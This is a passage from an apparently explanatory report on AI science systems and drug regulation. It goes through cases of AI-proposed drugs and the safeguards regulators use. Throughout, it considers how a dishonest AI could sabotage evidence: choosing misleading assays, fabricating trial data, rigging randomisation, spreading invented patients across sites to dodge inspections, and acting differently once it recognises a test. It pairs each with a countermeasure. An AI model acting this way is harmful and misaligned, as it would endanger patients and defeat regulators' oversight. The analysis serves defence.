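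But the system did have strong clues. A New Scientist article, reposted by forum user brianpeiris, reports that its material included the group's own 2023 paper about how these elements take phage tails. At that time the group believed an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. Co-Scientist may have reached the right answer by overlooking this supposed limit. Penadés said that everything was already published, "but in different bits", and that the system had put the pieces together. The people who wrote the introduction also knew the answer, which could have influenced what they put in it.

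The microbiologists had established the mechanism by experiment, so accepting it doesn't require trusting Co-Scientist. The claim about the AI's ability does rest on trust. A system that had somehow seen the unpublished manuscript would have passed the test perfectly, and only records of everything it retrieved could rule this out. One success also gives little idea of how often the top-ranked hypothesis is right. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that the Google study was more of a "showcase paper".

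### Drugs for leukaemia and liver fibrosis

Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs and combinations of drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the proposals looked beneficial in experiments on cell lines, and that Google's researchers think they need rigorous preclinical and clinical testing before anyone can call them treatments. Cell lines are leukaemia cells that laboratories keep growing for years. Many chemicals kill these cells, including many that would also kill a patient's healthy blood cells, so an AI could easily supply candidates that pass this test but are useless as medicines.

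The liver experiment was more demanding and included a comparison with a human expert. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether drugs that change how cells package and read their DNA could stop scarring. Co-Scientist suggested blocking three proteins, HDAC, BRD4 and DNMT1. Gary Peltz, who runs the Stanford laboratory, chose two others from the literature, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

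The team grew miniature livers from human stem cells, engineered so that collagen-producing cells glow. It then added TGFβ, a protein that triggers scarring, together with one of the drugs, and measured the glow and the number of surviving cells. Vorinostat, a cancer drug that blocks HDAC, prevented the scarring without poisoning the cells, as did three BRD4 blockers. The DNMT1 blocker failed and was too toxic to develop further. Neither of Peltz's choices reduced scarring.

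Two of the AI's three picks succeeded and neither of the expert's two did, which is weak evidence that the AI chooses better. If two of the five targets were going to work and the targets had been assigned at random, both would have landed among the AI's three picks 30% of the time. The comparison also included only one human expert. Peltz's choice of EZH2 was reasonable, because blocking it had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models. Either the mice or the miniature livers must be a poor guide to how an EZH2-blocking drug affects people, and nobody yet knows which.

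Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) describes vorinostat as blocking 91% of a damage response that can drive scarring. The 91% refers to changes in how the cells' DNA was packed, not to a reduction in scarring. Researchers also added the drugs at the same time as the trigger, so the experiment tested whether they prevent scarring, but most patients already have scars when they first see a doctor.

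Co-Scientist did not measure the glow, so it could not have passed off an inert drug as an active one. It could still have recommended drugs that work in miniature livers but fail in patients. Guan and colleagues note that many promising treatments for liver fibrosis have failed in clinical trials because they were unsafe or didn't work.

### Robin: two analyses of one experiment

Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, also analyses the experiments it proposes. Its developers asked it for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, describe the process:

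1. Robin went through 151 papers and proposed ten disease mechanisms. It ranked first the declining ability of cells at the back of the eye to swallow and clear away debris.
2. It reviewed about 400 more papers, suggested 30 existing drugs that might restore this ability, and had an AI judge rank them.
3. The researchers tested the top five on retinal cells. They added beads that light up once a cell has swallowed them, and an instrument measured the brightness of each cell.
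4. Robin analysed the readings, found that a compound called Y-27632 increased swallowing, and proposed further candidates.
5. The researchers tested ten of these. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

Robin calculated that ripasudil raised the cells' uptake of beads to 7.5 times that of untreated cells. A human scientist who analysed the same readings got 1.75 times. Both analyses discarded debris, clumps and dead cells before measuring brightness. The human also subtracted the background glow, but Ghareeb and colleagues say this glow was minimal, so the subtraction does not seem to explain a fourfold gap. The drug increased uptake in both analyses, but a laboratory that used the larger figure to plan its next experiment would probably make that experiment too small.

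The disagreement was discovered because the instrument's raw readings were available and a person reanalysed them. Robin's choices vary from run to run, so it can also run an analysis ten times and combine the results, but this would not remove a mistake common to all ten runs.

Other parts of the comparison are uncertain. The researchers used ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632 because they chose the highest dose they found in the literature for each drug. Ghareeb and colleagues accept that a proper comparison needs several doses. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, which they clear away in the eye, but the researchers used beads because they had them available. The number of drugs tested is also unclear. The scientific report gives five for the first round, whereas FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery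 with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), gives ten.

*Nature* published the paper on Robin in May 2026, at the same time as the one on Co-Scientist. By then the team had added a test in primary human retinal cells, which are closer to those in the eye than the original cell line. They had also added a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm and which nobody has given to a person. Nobody has reported a trial of either drug in patients with macular degeneration. A dishonest AI in Robin's position would have had its best opportunity to mislead at the first step, when it chose the test. It could have picked a measurement that its preferred drug was sure to improve but that has no bearing on eyesight.

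### Kosmos: 102 statements

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research question from a scientist, runs for up to 12 hours and writes three or four reports. Every statement in the reports cites either a paper or analysis code. In the paper *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to judge the accuracy of 102 statements from three reports. Without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, the experts had to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature.

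| Kind of statement | Judged correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages. With only 19 interpretations, the true share of correct ones could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. The developers selected the three reports and described them as representative.

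Errors add up when a conclusion depends on several statements. If it depends on five results from data analysis, each with an 85.5% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is only 46%. If it also depends on one interpretation, the chance that all six statements are right falls to 26%. Before acting on a Kosmos report, a reader therefore has to trace the few statements the conclusion depends on, which the citations make fairly easy.

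In one of the reports, Kosmos got the numbers right but misinterpreted them in part. It analysed chemical measurements from the brains of mice that researchers had cooled to protect them from injury, without access to the researchers' own findings, which were unpublished at the time. Its estimates for the 15 most affected substances agreed almost perfectly with theirs, and it also concluded that the cold brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Since both analyses used the same measurements, the agreement shows that Kosmos calculated correctly, but it does not replicate the experiment. Kosmos also ruled out the possibility that the brains were making these building blocks from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data could not support this claim, because they came from a single point in time and testing it requires measurements over time.

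Unlike the fibrosis package, Kosmos used data supplied by others, so its statements about the data could be checked by recalculation. But a dishonest source could report every number correctly and deliberately misinterpret them, and readers are used to finding honest mistakes in interpretation.

### The A-Lab's disputed materials

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic compounds. Software chooses the recipes, robots mix and heat the powders, and an instrument records how the product scatters X-rays at different angles. Machine-learning software then analyzes this diffraction pattern to determine whether the product contains the target compound. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

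Chemists outside the project, including Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London, examined the diffraction patterns and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024), raises two main objections.

To identify a compound, an analyst calculates the pattern that a proposed crystal structure would produce and adjusts the structure until the calculated and measured patterns agree. Leeman and colleagues found that the automated fitting software did this unreliably and accepted matches that an experienced crystallographer would have rejected.

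The other is about disorder. Suppose a predicted compound contains two metals that occupy separate, regularly alternating positions. In a real sample, the two metals often share the same positions at random, and the resulting mixture is frequently already known. Regular alternation usually produces extra peaks in the diffraction pattern, so if those peaks are missing, the sample is probably the disordered material. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were likely to be known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

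Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that a human could analyse the patterns better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. The team continued to defend its claim to have made the target compounds. The reply is a reasonable defence of the robots, which did carry out the syntheses with little human help. But it doesn't address the objection about disorder, because a laboratory that can't distinguish new compounds from known ones can't determine how many it has discovered.

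In the terms used earlier, the verdict was "target present", the artefact was a diffraction pattern, and the claim was that a new material existed. The same automated system made and judged each sample, and the error lasted until outsiders looked at the patterns. A dishonest source could make the problem harder by choosing metals that scatter X-rays almost equally, such as iron and cobalt, so that the telltale extra peaks would be too faint to see. A checker could then use neutrons, which iron and cobalt scatter quite differently.

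### How the examples were chosen

Apart from the critics' analysis of the A-Lab, every test so far involved the system's developer or people working with the developer. Developers also choose which results to publish. The report on Robin includes proposals for ten more diseases but no laboratory tests of them. A developer who tested all ten and published only the encouraging results would mislead readers in the same way as an AI that reports only one of its twelve assays.

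The published cases cannot give a system's success rate, because projects that produced nothing are much less likely to become papers. Some failures appear in print, such as the toxic DNMT1 blocker and the 21 Kosmos statements that the judges rejected, but they come from projects that succeeded overall. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that the Co-Scientist and Robin papers present only biological data and mostly straightforward hypotheses, for example that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. These claims are comparatively easy to test, so a good record on them may not carry over to a complicated account of how a disease develops.

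A developer could correct much of this by giving an outside body a list of problems before running the system, then reporting what happened to every proposal the system made. Even a complete record would be evidence that the system is competent, but not that it is honest.

### Rentosertib in patients

Rentosertib is the closest real counterpart to the hypothetical fibrosis compound. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, lung scarring with no known cause, by blocking TNIK, an enzyme that helps activate the fibroblasts that lay down collagen. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that once the structure of part of the enzyme was known, Insilico's AI system generated molecules that would attach to a particular amino acid there and fill a deep pocket next to it.

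Insilico tested the drug in China in a phase 2a trial, an early trial that mainly examines safety. It randomly assigned 71 patients to four groups of roughly equal size, which took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day or a placebo for 12 weeks. All patients could keep taking their usual medicines. The review describes the drug as safe and tolerable, with rare side effects that included liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium.

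The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, which normally declines in this disease. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 60 mg group and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group, a difference of about 119 ml. *ERS Congress 2025*, an account of a European lung conference, gives almost the same figure for placebo but a gain of 188 ml for the treated patients, which would make the benefit about 208 ml. The discrepancy may be a human author's mistake, and it is a good reason to take such figures from the trial's own data.

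The groups were too small to show whether the drug works. With about 18 patients in each, and assuming individual changes have a standard deviation of 180 ml, the margin of error on the difference is about 120 ml, so the true benefit could be anywhere from close to zero to 240 ml. The 60 mg group was also one of three that received the drug. Even if rentosertib did nothing, the best of three such groups would beat the placebo group by an average of about 36 ml by chance.

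Safety is uncertain for the same reason. About 53 patients took rentosertib, so a side effect that affects one patient in 100 had a 59% chance of not appearing, and the trial would have missed any harm that takes longer than 12 weeks to develop. A source that wanted to hurt patients would aim for rare or delayed harms like these.

The trial removed the need to trust the AI on the most important question, whether the drug improves patients' breathing. The AI's reasons for proposing the molecule don't affect how much air patients can breathe out, and the AI can't alter the result as long as it has no hand in the measurements or the analysis. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. Treated patients had lower blood levels of proteins linked to scarring, which fits the claim that the drug works by blocking TNIK, but a drug that reduced scarring in some other way could lower them too.

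Larger trials should narrow these uncertainties. The scoping review lists a second phase 2a trial, planned for 60 patients in the United States. In July, Insilico Medicine announced in *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) that the drug was moving to phase 3, which is meant to establish whether a treatment works. On 9 September, Insilico Medicine (2026) reported that the first patient had received a dose in this trial, GENESIS-IPF-3, which it calls the first phase 3 trial of a drug developed with generative AI.

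## Clinical trials and the regulators' ranking of evidence

Drug regulators have long had to judge results from sources with a strong reason to mislead them. A company that hopes to sell a drug usually designs the trials, pays for them, collects the data and writes the report. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) therefore set rules for running trials and send inspectors to compare the company's data with hospital records. Most of these rules work the same way when an AI has proposed the drug.

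### Ranking evidence by its protection against error

An evidence hierarchy ranks study designs by how well they guard against error. Expert opinion and arguments from a drug's mechanism are near the bottom. Observational studies, which compare patients who happened to take a drug with patients who didn't, rank above these, and randomised trials rank above observational studies. Systematic reviews that combine several randomised trials are usually at the top.

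Regulators give explanations of how a drug works a low rank because plausible ones have often been wrong. For years doctors treated idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis with a combination of three drugs, two of which suppress the immune system, because they thought inflammation drove the scarring. In a randomised trial published in 2012, 8 of 77 patients on the combination died, compared with 1 of 78 on placebo. The AI's explanation of how the fibrosis compound works ranks equally low, however detailed it is.

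Most guideline writers now use a more flexible system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies normally starts at low. Five kinds of problem can lower the rating:

- risk of bias, such as patients knowing which treatment they received;
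- inconsistency between studies;
- indirectness, when the patients, treatment or outcome differ from the ones that matter;
- imprecision, when there are too few patients or events;
- publication bias, when unfavourable studies seem to be missing.

Observational evidence can also move up the ranking if the effect is very large, if higher doses have larger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

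Suppose the fibrosis compound does well in a sound trial of 300 patients. The evidence starts with a high rating. It drops one level if the margin of error includes a trivially small benefit, and another if the trial measured lung capacity for six months when patients mainly want to know whether they will live longer. If both apply, the rating is low, which means that the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate.

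A fabricated trial can report perfect randomisation, no dropouts and a narrow margin of error. GRADE would then rate it above a genuine trial with ordinary flaws, because the five problems do not include invented patients. The audit at *Anaesthesia* showed that this is a practical concern. Reviewers therefore need a separate check on whether a trial is genuine, such as INSPECT-SR, before they rate its evidence.

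### What each stage could show about the fibrosis compound

A drug normally goes through several stages of testing, and each one exposes more people to it than the last.

| Stage | Usual size | What it could show about the compound | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | Usually two species, one of them not a rodent | Organ damage, damage to DNA, the toxic dose | Harms that occur only in people |
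| Phase 1 | 20–100 people, often healthy | How long it stays in the blood, common side effects | Whether it helps patients |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | A suitable dose, early signs of benefit | A modest benefit, uncommon harms |
| Phase 3 | About 300–3,000 patients | Whether it slows the disease | Rare or delayed harms |
| After approval | Everyone who takes it | Rare harms, effects of long use | Harms that nobody connects with the drug |

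The early stages protect people mainly from harms that are common and appear quickly. In a phase 1 trial that gives the compound to 50 people, a side effect that affects 1 in 20 has a 92% chance of appearing at least once, while one that affects 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance.

The animal studies are also a limited test of whether the compound works. Researchers often use bleomycin, a cancer drug, to scar the lungs of mice. These scars can partly heal without treatment, whereas patients' scars generally get worse, so a compound that speeds up healing in mice may do nothing for patients.

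If people independent of the AI run these stages, fabricated data cannot make the compound look safe in dogs or effective in patients. It can still expose volunteers to a drug that nobody would have given them if the data had been real.

### Why randomisation works whatever the drug's origin

A trial has to separate the drug's effect from everything else that could change the outcome. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for drug companies, lists spontaneous changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation as other influences. Four precautions deal with these and with selective reporting.

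Randomisation makes patients who would have done well anyway equally likely to be in either group. Suppose half the patients have a slow form of the disease and lose 100 ml of lung capacity a year, while the other half lose 300 ml. With random assignment, both groups lose about 200 ml on average if the drug does nothing. If instead 70% of the drug group and 30% of the placebo group have the slow form, the groups lose an average of 160 ml and 240 ml, and the useless drug appears to save 80 ml a year.

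Concealed allocation prevents the people enrolling patients from deliberately making the treatment groups unequal. They must not know which treatment the next patient will get, because a doctor who knows could hold back a very sick patient until the next place is for a placebo. Most large trials use a central computer system that reveals the assignment only after the patient has joined.

Blinding hides which treatment each patient is getting from both the patients and those who assess them. It matters when measuring lung capacity because patients have to blow as hard as they can, and those who believe they are taking a new drug may try harder. The FDA warns that a drug's effects can reveal who is taking it. If the fibrosis compound causes diarrhoea, many patients will guess which group they are in. An independent assessor who knows nothing about patients' side effects can remove bias from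 the assessment, but patients' guesses may still affect how hard they blow.

Preregistration prevents anybody from choosing a favourable outcome after seeing the results, and it leaves a public record of trials whose results never appear. Laboratory assays have no similar register, so an AI that runs twelve assays can easily omit eleven of them. A trial register is only useful if people report to it. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that results for novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 took longer on average to appear in public than the one-year legal limit.

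These precautions work equally well whatever the AI's motives, provided it has no part in carrying them out. If it runs the randomisation system, for example, it can put the healthier patients in the drug group, and if it can edit the results, none of the four precautions will prevent it from falsifying them.

### Checking that the data are real

Regulators rely on a separate set of rules to make fabrication difficult. Good laboratory practice covers animal and laboratory studies of safety. The FDA introduced its rules in 1978, after inspectors found invented and badly kept data at laboratories that tested drugs. A laboratory must keep its raw data and have a quality assurance unit whose members do not work on the studies they inspect. In studies longer than four weeks, it must also keep a sample of each batch of the drug, so that a chemist can later confirm what the animals received.

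These rules don't cover early exploratory experiments, so they normally wouldn't apply to the 240-well assay, even if its results determined the dose in the first trial.

Good clinical practice, the standard for trials in people, covers consent, record keeping and the responsibilities of doctors and companies. One of its main tools is source data verification, in which a monitor compares the figures in the trial database with the original hospital records. Monitors usually work for the company or its contractor, so regulators also send their own inspectors.

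Electronic systems need an audit trail, an automatic record of who entered, changed or deleted each value and when. Under US rules a change must not hide the earlier entry. An audit trail can show that someone altered 40 lung measurements the night before the analysis, but not that a nurse originally typed in a false value. It also gives little protection against an AI agent that has administrator access to the database.

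Inspections are strong checks but rare. The US health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the FDA had inspected about 1% of trial sites over six years. The agency concentrates on the sites that matter most to the result, such as those with many patients. It discovered one of the best-known frauds this way.

### A fraud that reached the FDA

In 2001 Aventis wanted to sell telithromycin (Ketek), an antibiotic, in the United States. The FDA worried about liver damage and asked for more safety data. Aventis ran a trial called Study 3014 with more than 24,000 patients at over 1,800 doctors' practices, and submitted the results in 2002. David Ross, who reviewed the drug's safety for the FDA, described what followed in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007.

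The FDA sent an inspector to the practice that had enrolled the most patients, more than 400, and the inspector found fraud, including patients the doctor had made up. The doctor later received a 57-month prison sentence. Inspections of nine other large sites found serious violations, and the FDA referred four of the ten sites for criminal investigation.

Monitors had visited the practice before the FDA did. An employee of the contractor that monitored the trial told Congress in 2007 that she had found signs of fraud and reported them. Aventis denied knowingly submitting fraudulent data. Whether or not Aventis knew, the data passed through its own checks, and only an outside inspector with access to the original records established the fraud.

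According to Ross, even after the fraud was found, FDA managers had Study 3014 presented to an advisory committee in January 2003 without telling its members about the problems, and the committee voted for approval. The FDA approved the drug in 2004, saying it had relied on safety reports from other countries instead of the study.

The inspection was effective because the FDA chose the largest site. If it had picked ten of the 1,800 sites at random, it would have had about a 0.6% chance of including that one. But choosing the largest site would not catch a source that spread its inventions more thinly, for example by adding one false patient at each of 400 sites so that no site stood out. Ten random inspections would then have a 92% chance of reaching at least one affected site, although an inspector who found a single missing patient might take it for a clerical error. A regulator that expects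 a careful adversary should probably inspect some large sites and some random ones.

### How many trials the FDA expects

US law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works before the FDA can approve it. The evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled investigations, and must allow qualified experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug has its claimed effect. The FDA's traditional requirement of two successful trials dates from the 1960s, according to Eyewire's *FDA officially shifts to one trial standard for new drug approvals*, although a 1997 law also allowed one trial with confirmatory evidence.

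In a journal article, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, a senior official, announced the February 2026 change to a one-trial default. In a July 2026 statement published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), Representative Diana DeGette complained that announcements in journals and podcasts had left researchers unsure what was official. By then Makary had stepped down. RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* reports that the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, retreated from some of the policies announced in journals.

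The one-trial approach has a firmer basis than a journal article, because the FDA set it out in its draft guidance of June 2026. A company can rely on one trial in two ways:

- The trial meets the usual standard, and strong confirmatory evidence supports it, generally from trials of the same drug in a related disease or of similar drugs.
- The trial is "highly persuasive", and evidence from the early stages of development supports it.

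The FDA may still recommend a second trial, for example if the first excluded some of the people who would take the drug or was too small to assess safety. The draft does not use the word "default", but Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) interprets it as making one trial the default. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* says the draft in practice reverses the burden of justification, since companies used to have to explain why one trial was enough. As of late 2026, the default is therefore one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence, though the guidance is a non-binding draft.

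Practice changed earlier. Kaplan found that from 2017 onwards, novel drug approvals were most often based on one study, and considers this a reason for concern about the strength of the evidence.

Makary and Prasad argue that better scientific methods and broader sources of data have made the two-trial rule outdated, and Beaney reports that they deny relaxing the standard. They have a point as far as luck is concerned. Suppose 1,000 drugs reach their final trials and 50 work. The table compares three policies, assuming each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works.

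| Policy | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | Patients needed per drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial, 2.5% false-positive rate | 45 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Two trials, 2.5% each | 41 | 0.6 | 2,000 |
| One larger trial, 0.0625% | 45 | 0.6 | 1,930 |

If approval requires only a single trial at the ordinary threshold, about a third of the approved drugs here are useless. But one trial nearly twice as large, with a stricter threshold, guards against lucky results just as well as two trials do, and leads to the approval of slightly more of the drugs that work. In the draft, the FDA warns that the ordinary threshold may be too lenient when a drug is unlikely to work, for instance because the disease or the drug's mechanism is poorly understood.

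A larger trial does not protect against a flaw in the trial itself. In the same draft, the FDA writes that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive because an unrecognised flaw is less likely to affect both. Two trials run by separate organisations also make fraud harder, because a dishonest source has to corrupt two databases instead of one. A fabricator can also easily supply several of the features that the FDA looks for in a highly persuasive trial, such as little missing data and consistent results across outcomes and groups of patients.

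When an AI has proposed the drug, the confirmatory evidence needs the most care because the AI could have supplied it. Under the FDA's second route, this evidence can come from the early-stage results that justified starting the trial, and for some serious diseases the FDA may accept laboratory evidence about the mechanism. The FDA is less likely to accept evidence about the mechanism for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, because it expects the disease to be well understood and this one has no known cause. For other diseases, the FDA could require someone independent of the AI to reproduce any laboratory result that takes the place of a second trial.

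The FDA also accepts more uncertainty when a disease is rare, deadly and hard to treat. Lung fibrosis fits this description fairly well, though existing drugs slow it down. A company could therefore argue for a more lenient threshold in the kind of trial where the AI's early data had given a false impression of the drug's chances.

### Matching the evidence to the remaining uncertainty

The law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi want the FDA to state which uncertainty each requirement is meant to resolve. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, they propose that regulators accept a validated model, laboratory data or a smaller study if it can resolve the uncertainty, and require a randomised trial if nothing else can.

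How much a trial in patients adds depends on the drug. A biosimilar is a near copy of a complex biological medicine, and laboratories can compare it with the original so closely that another trial sometimes adds very little. At the other extreme is a new Alzheimer's drug that acts on a target nobody has tested in people. A model may predict that the drug works, but only a trial can show whether patients get better.

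The fibrosis compound is much closer to the Alzheimer's drug. Epstein and Niazi would probably require a full trial of its benefits, but might accept a model for a narrower question, such as which doses to compare. They also want developers to test such models against patients' outcomes, not just against other models. They want reviewers to see the training data, the assumptions and the ways the models fail.

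Their principle is sensible, but regulators have to estimate the remaining uncertainty from the evidence they have. If a dishonest AI produced that evidence, the uncertainty will look smaller than it is, and the regulator may waive the study that would have exposed the problem. The biosimilar case avoids this because any laboratory can take a vial and repeat the comparison. A regulator could apply the principle safely by counting only evidence that someone other than the source has produced or reproduced.

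### The FDA's seven steps for AI models

In January 2025 the FDA proposed a procedure for deciding when to rely on an AI model's output. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) explains it with an imaginary Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The drug's developer now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants who can go home instead.

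1. Define the question. Here it is which participants can safely go home after a dose.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model does and what other evidence will inform the decision. The model sorts participants by their characteristics and laboratory values, and nothing else influences the decision.
3. Assess the model risk. This combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. Both are high for Drug A, so the risk is high.
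4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility. The company describes the model, its training data and how it will test the model on separate data. Riskier models need stricter tests and more detail.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use. If it isn't, the company can add other evidence, test the model more rigorously, introduce safeguards, change the model, or give up or revise the proposed use.

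The FDA follows Drug A only through the third step, because the later steps depend on the details of each case. It contrasts Drug A with Drug B, an injection whose manufacturer uses AI to check the fill level of every vial from images. A wrong volume could cause dosing errors, so the consequences are serious. But staff also measure a sample of vials from each batch, which reduces the model's influence and lowers the overall risk to medium.

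The guidance doesn't cover drug discovery. An AI that proposed the fibrosis compound would not have to follow the seven steps, but one that predicted the compound's toxicity in place of an animal study would. The EMA took a slightly different position in a 2024 paper. It regarded discovery as low-risk because a poor model mostly harms the company that uses it, but expected higher standards if the results became part of the evidence for approval. Under that approach, the 240-well assay would need closer attention once a company cited it in an application.

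The guidance still seems to be a draft. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), updated on 18 October, describes it as one. On 16 November the FDA (2026) called a regulatory framework for AI a key priority, but its main AI page did not announce a final version. Staff turnover may have slowed the work. Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) reports that the agency's chief AI officer and acting chief information officer have left, as has Makary. Tala Fakhouri, whom the FDA had listed as a contact for the draft, told Bilodeau it was unclear who was now leading the agency's AI efforts.

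On 14 January 2026, the FDA and the EMA released ten joint principles for AI that generates or analyses evidence in laboratory studies, trials, manufacturing and monitoring after approval. Like the draft, *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* (FDA, 2026) calls for a clear context of use and checks proportionate to the risk. Developers should also test the whole system, including the people who work with the AI, and keep re-evaluating it in use. The principle on data is the most useful against deception because it calls for "traceable, and verifiable" records of where data came from and how they were processed.

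### Unreliable models and dishonest ones

Both documents were written for models that make mistakes. The FDA defines credibility as trust in a model's performance, which companies mainly establish by testing the model on data it has not seen. This catches a model that has memorised its training data or learned from unrepresentative patients, but not one that recognises the test and behaves differently afterwards. The draft warns that performance may change over time, but it attributes this to new kinds of data or changes in the model. It comes closest to considering an adversary when it mentions cybersecurity, which it excludes.

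The FDA also explains that "model risk" does not mean risk intrinsic to the model, so two models with the same job would receive the same risk rating even if one had a record of deceiving its users.

Much of the evidence comes from the company, which may keep its report on file until the FDA asks for it. The guidance also exempts AI that helps to write an application, as long as this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. This exemption is reasonable for a model that sometimes writes clumsily, but a dishonest model could describe a liver problem so that reviewers overlook it, and the company might not realise that the exemption no longer applied.

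Reducing a model's influence works much better against dishonesty. If staff choose a random sample of Drug B's vials themselves and measure them without the AI's help, they can catch a bad vial without knowing why the AI passed it.

The company could add a similar check for Drug A. Suppose the model classifies 500 participants as low-risk, and the company keeps a random 50 of them in hospital anyway. If 10% of the supposedly low-risk participants would have the reaction, the company has a 99% chance of seeing at least one case among the 50. If only 1% would, the chance is about 39%. The check exposes a badly wrong or dishonest model fairly quickly, but because the reaction is so dangerous, the company might have to observe many more people before sending anyone home.

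Regulators could also weaken their independence by relying on AI. Bilodeau reports that the FDA has a language model called Elsa, which summarises and writes reports for its staff, and that the agency plans to use AI agents in reviews and inspections. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the company's AI would not be an independent check. The agency would need to test any AI reviewer with planted flaws and have people or a random draw choose the inspection sites.

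### Harms too rare for a trial to detect

Even an honest and well-run trial can miss a rare harm. Suppose a harm strikes a fraction p of patients. The chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none is approximately

p = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 3,000 patients take the fibrosis compound and none suffers liver failure, the checker can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 1 in 1,000. With 300 patients, the limit is only 1 in 100.

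If a drug causes a harm in 1 in 10,000 patients, a trial with 3,000 treated patients has only about a 26% chance of seeing a case (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). Raising the chance to 95% would take about 30,000 treated patients. If the harm is liver failure, a single case may also prove little, since some people develop it without taking the drug.

Delayed harms are even harder to detect, because few patients take a new drug for long before approval. For medicines that people take for years for diseases that are not life-threatening, an international guideline suggests treating about 1,500 patients, but only about 100 need to have taken the drug for a year. If none of those 100 suffers a particular harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the one-year risk. The FDA notes in its 2026 draft that a trial large enough to show a benefit may be too small or too short to show safety, and that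 a company may then need another trial. This problem is more likely when a company relies on one trial.

Regulators therefore continue to monitor a drug after approval. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects, and analysts look for combinations of drug and harm that occur more often than expected. These reports work best for unusual harms. If 100,000 people take the compound and 1 in 10,000 suffers liver failure, there will be about ten cases. If doctors report only one case in ten, the FDA can expect a single report.

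Reports are much less useful when the side effect is a common illness. Suppose the compound raises the yearly risk of a heart attack from 2% to 2.5%. That would cause 500 extra heart attacks a year among 100,000 patients, but no individual doctor would notice. The FDA can search for such differences in insurance claims and hospital records through its Sentinel system. These comparisons are observational, so a drug may look dangerous only because doctors give it to sicker patients. The agency can also require the company to run another trial.

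Companies increasingly use AI to sort side-effect reports. The FDA's 2025 draft gives this as an example and says that companies generally keep the documents about such systems in-house and show them to inspectors on request. A company should not let the AI that proposed a compound decide which reports count as side effects. Regulators relying on these reports also act only after people have been hurt. By June 2006 the FDA had identified 12 cases of acute liver failure, four of them fatal, in patients who had taken telithromycin. In February 2007 it withdrew approval for two of the drug's three uses.

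## Where subtle sabotage could pass the checks

A compound could pass every check described so far and still harm patients, and a source could do serious damage without saying anything false. Nobody has documented an AI system doing either with a medicine, so the best evidence comes from older cases. In two, people adulterated a product so that it passed the standard tests, and in another, an honest mistake went undetected for three decades.

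### Adulterants that passed the standard tests

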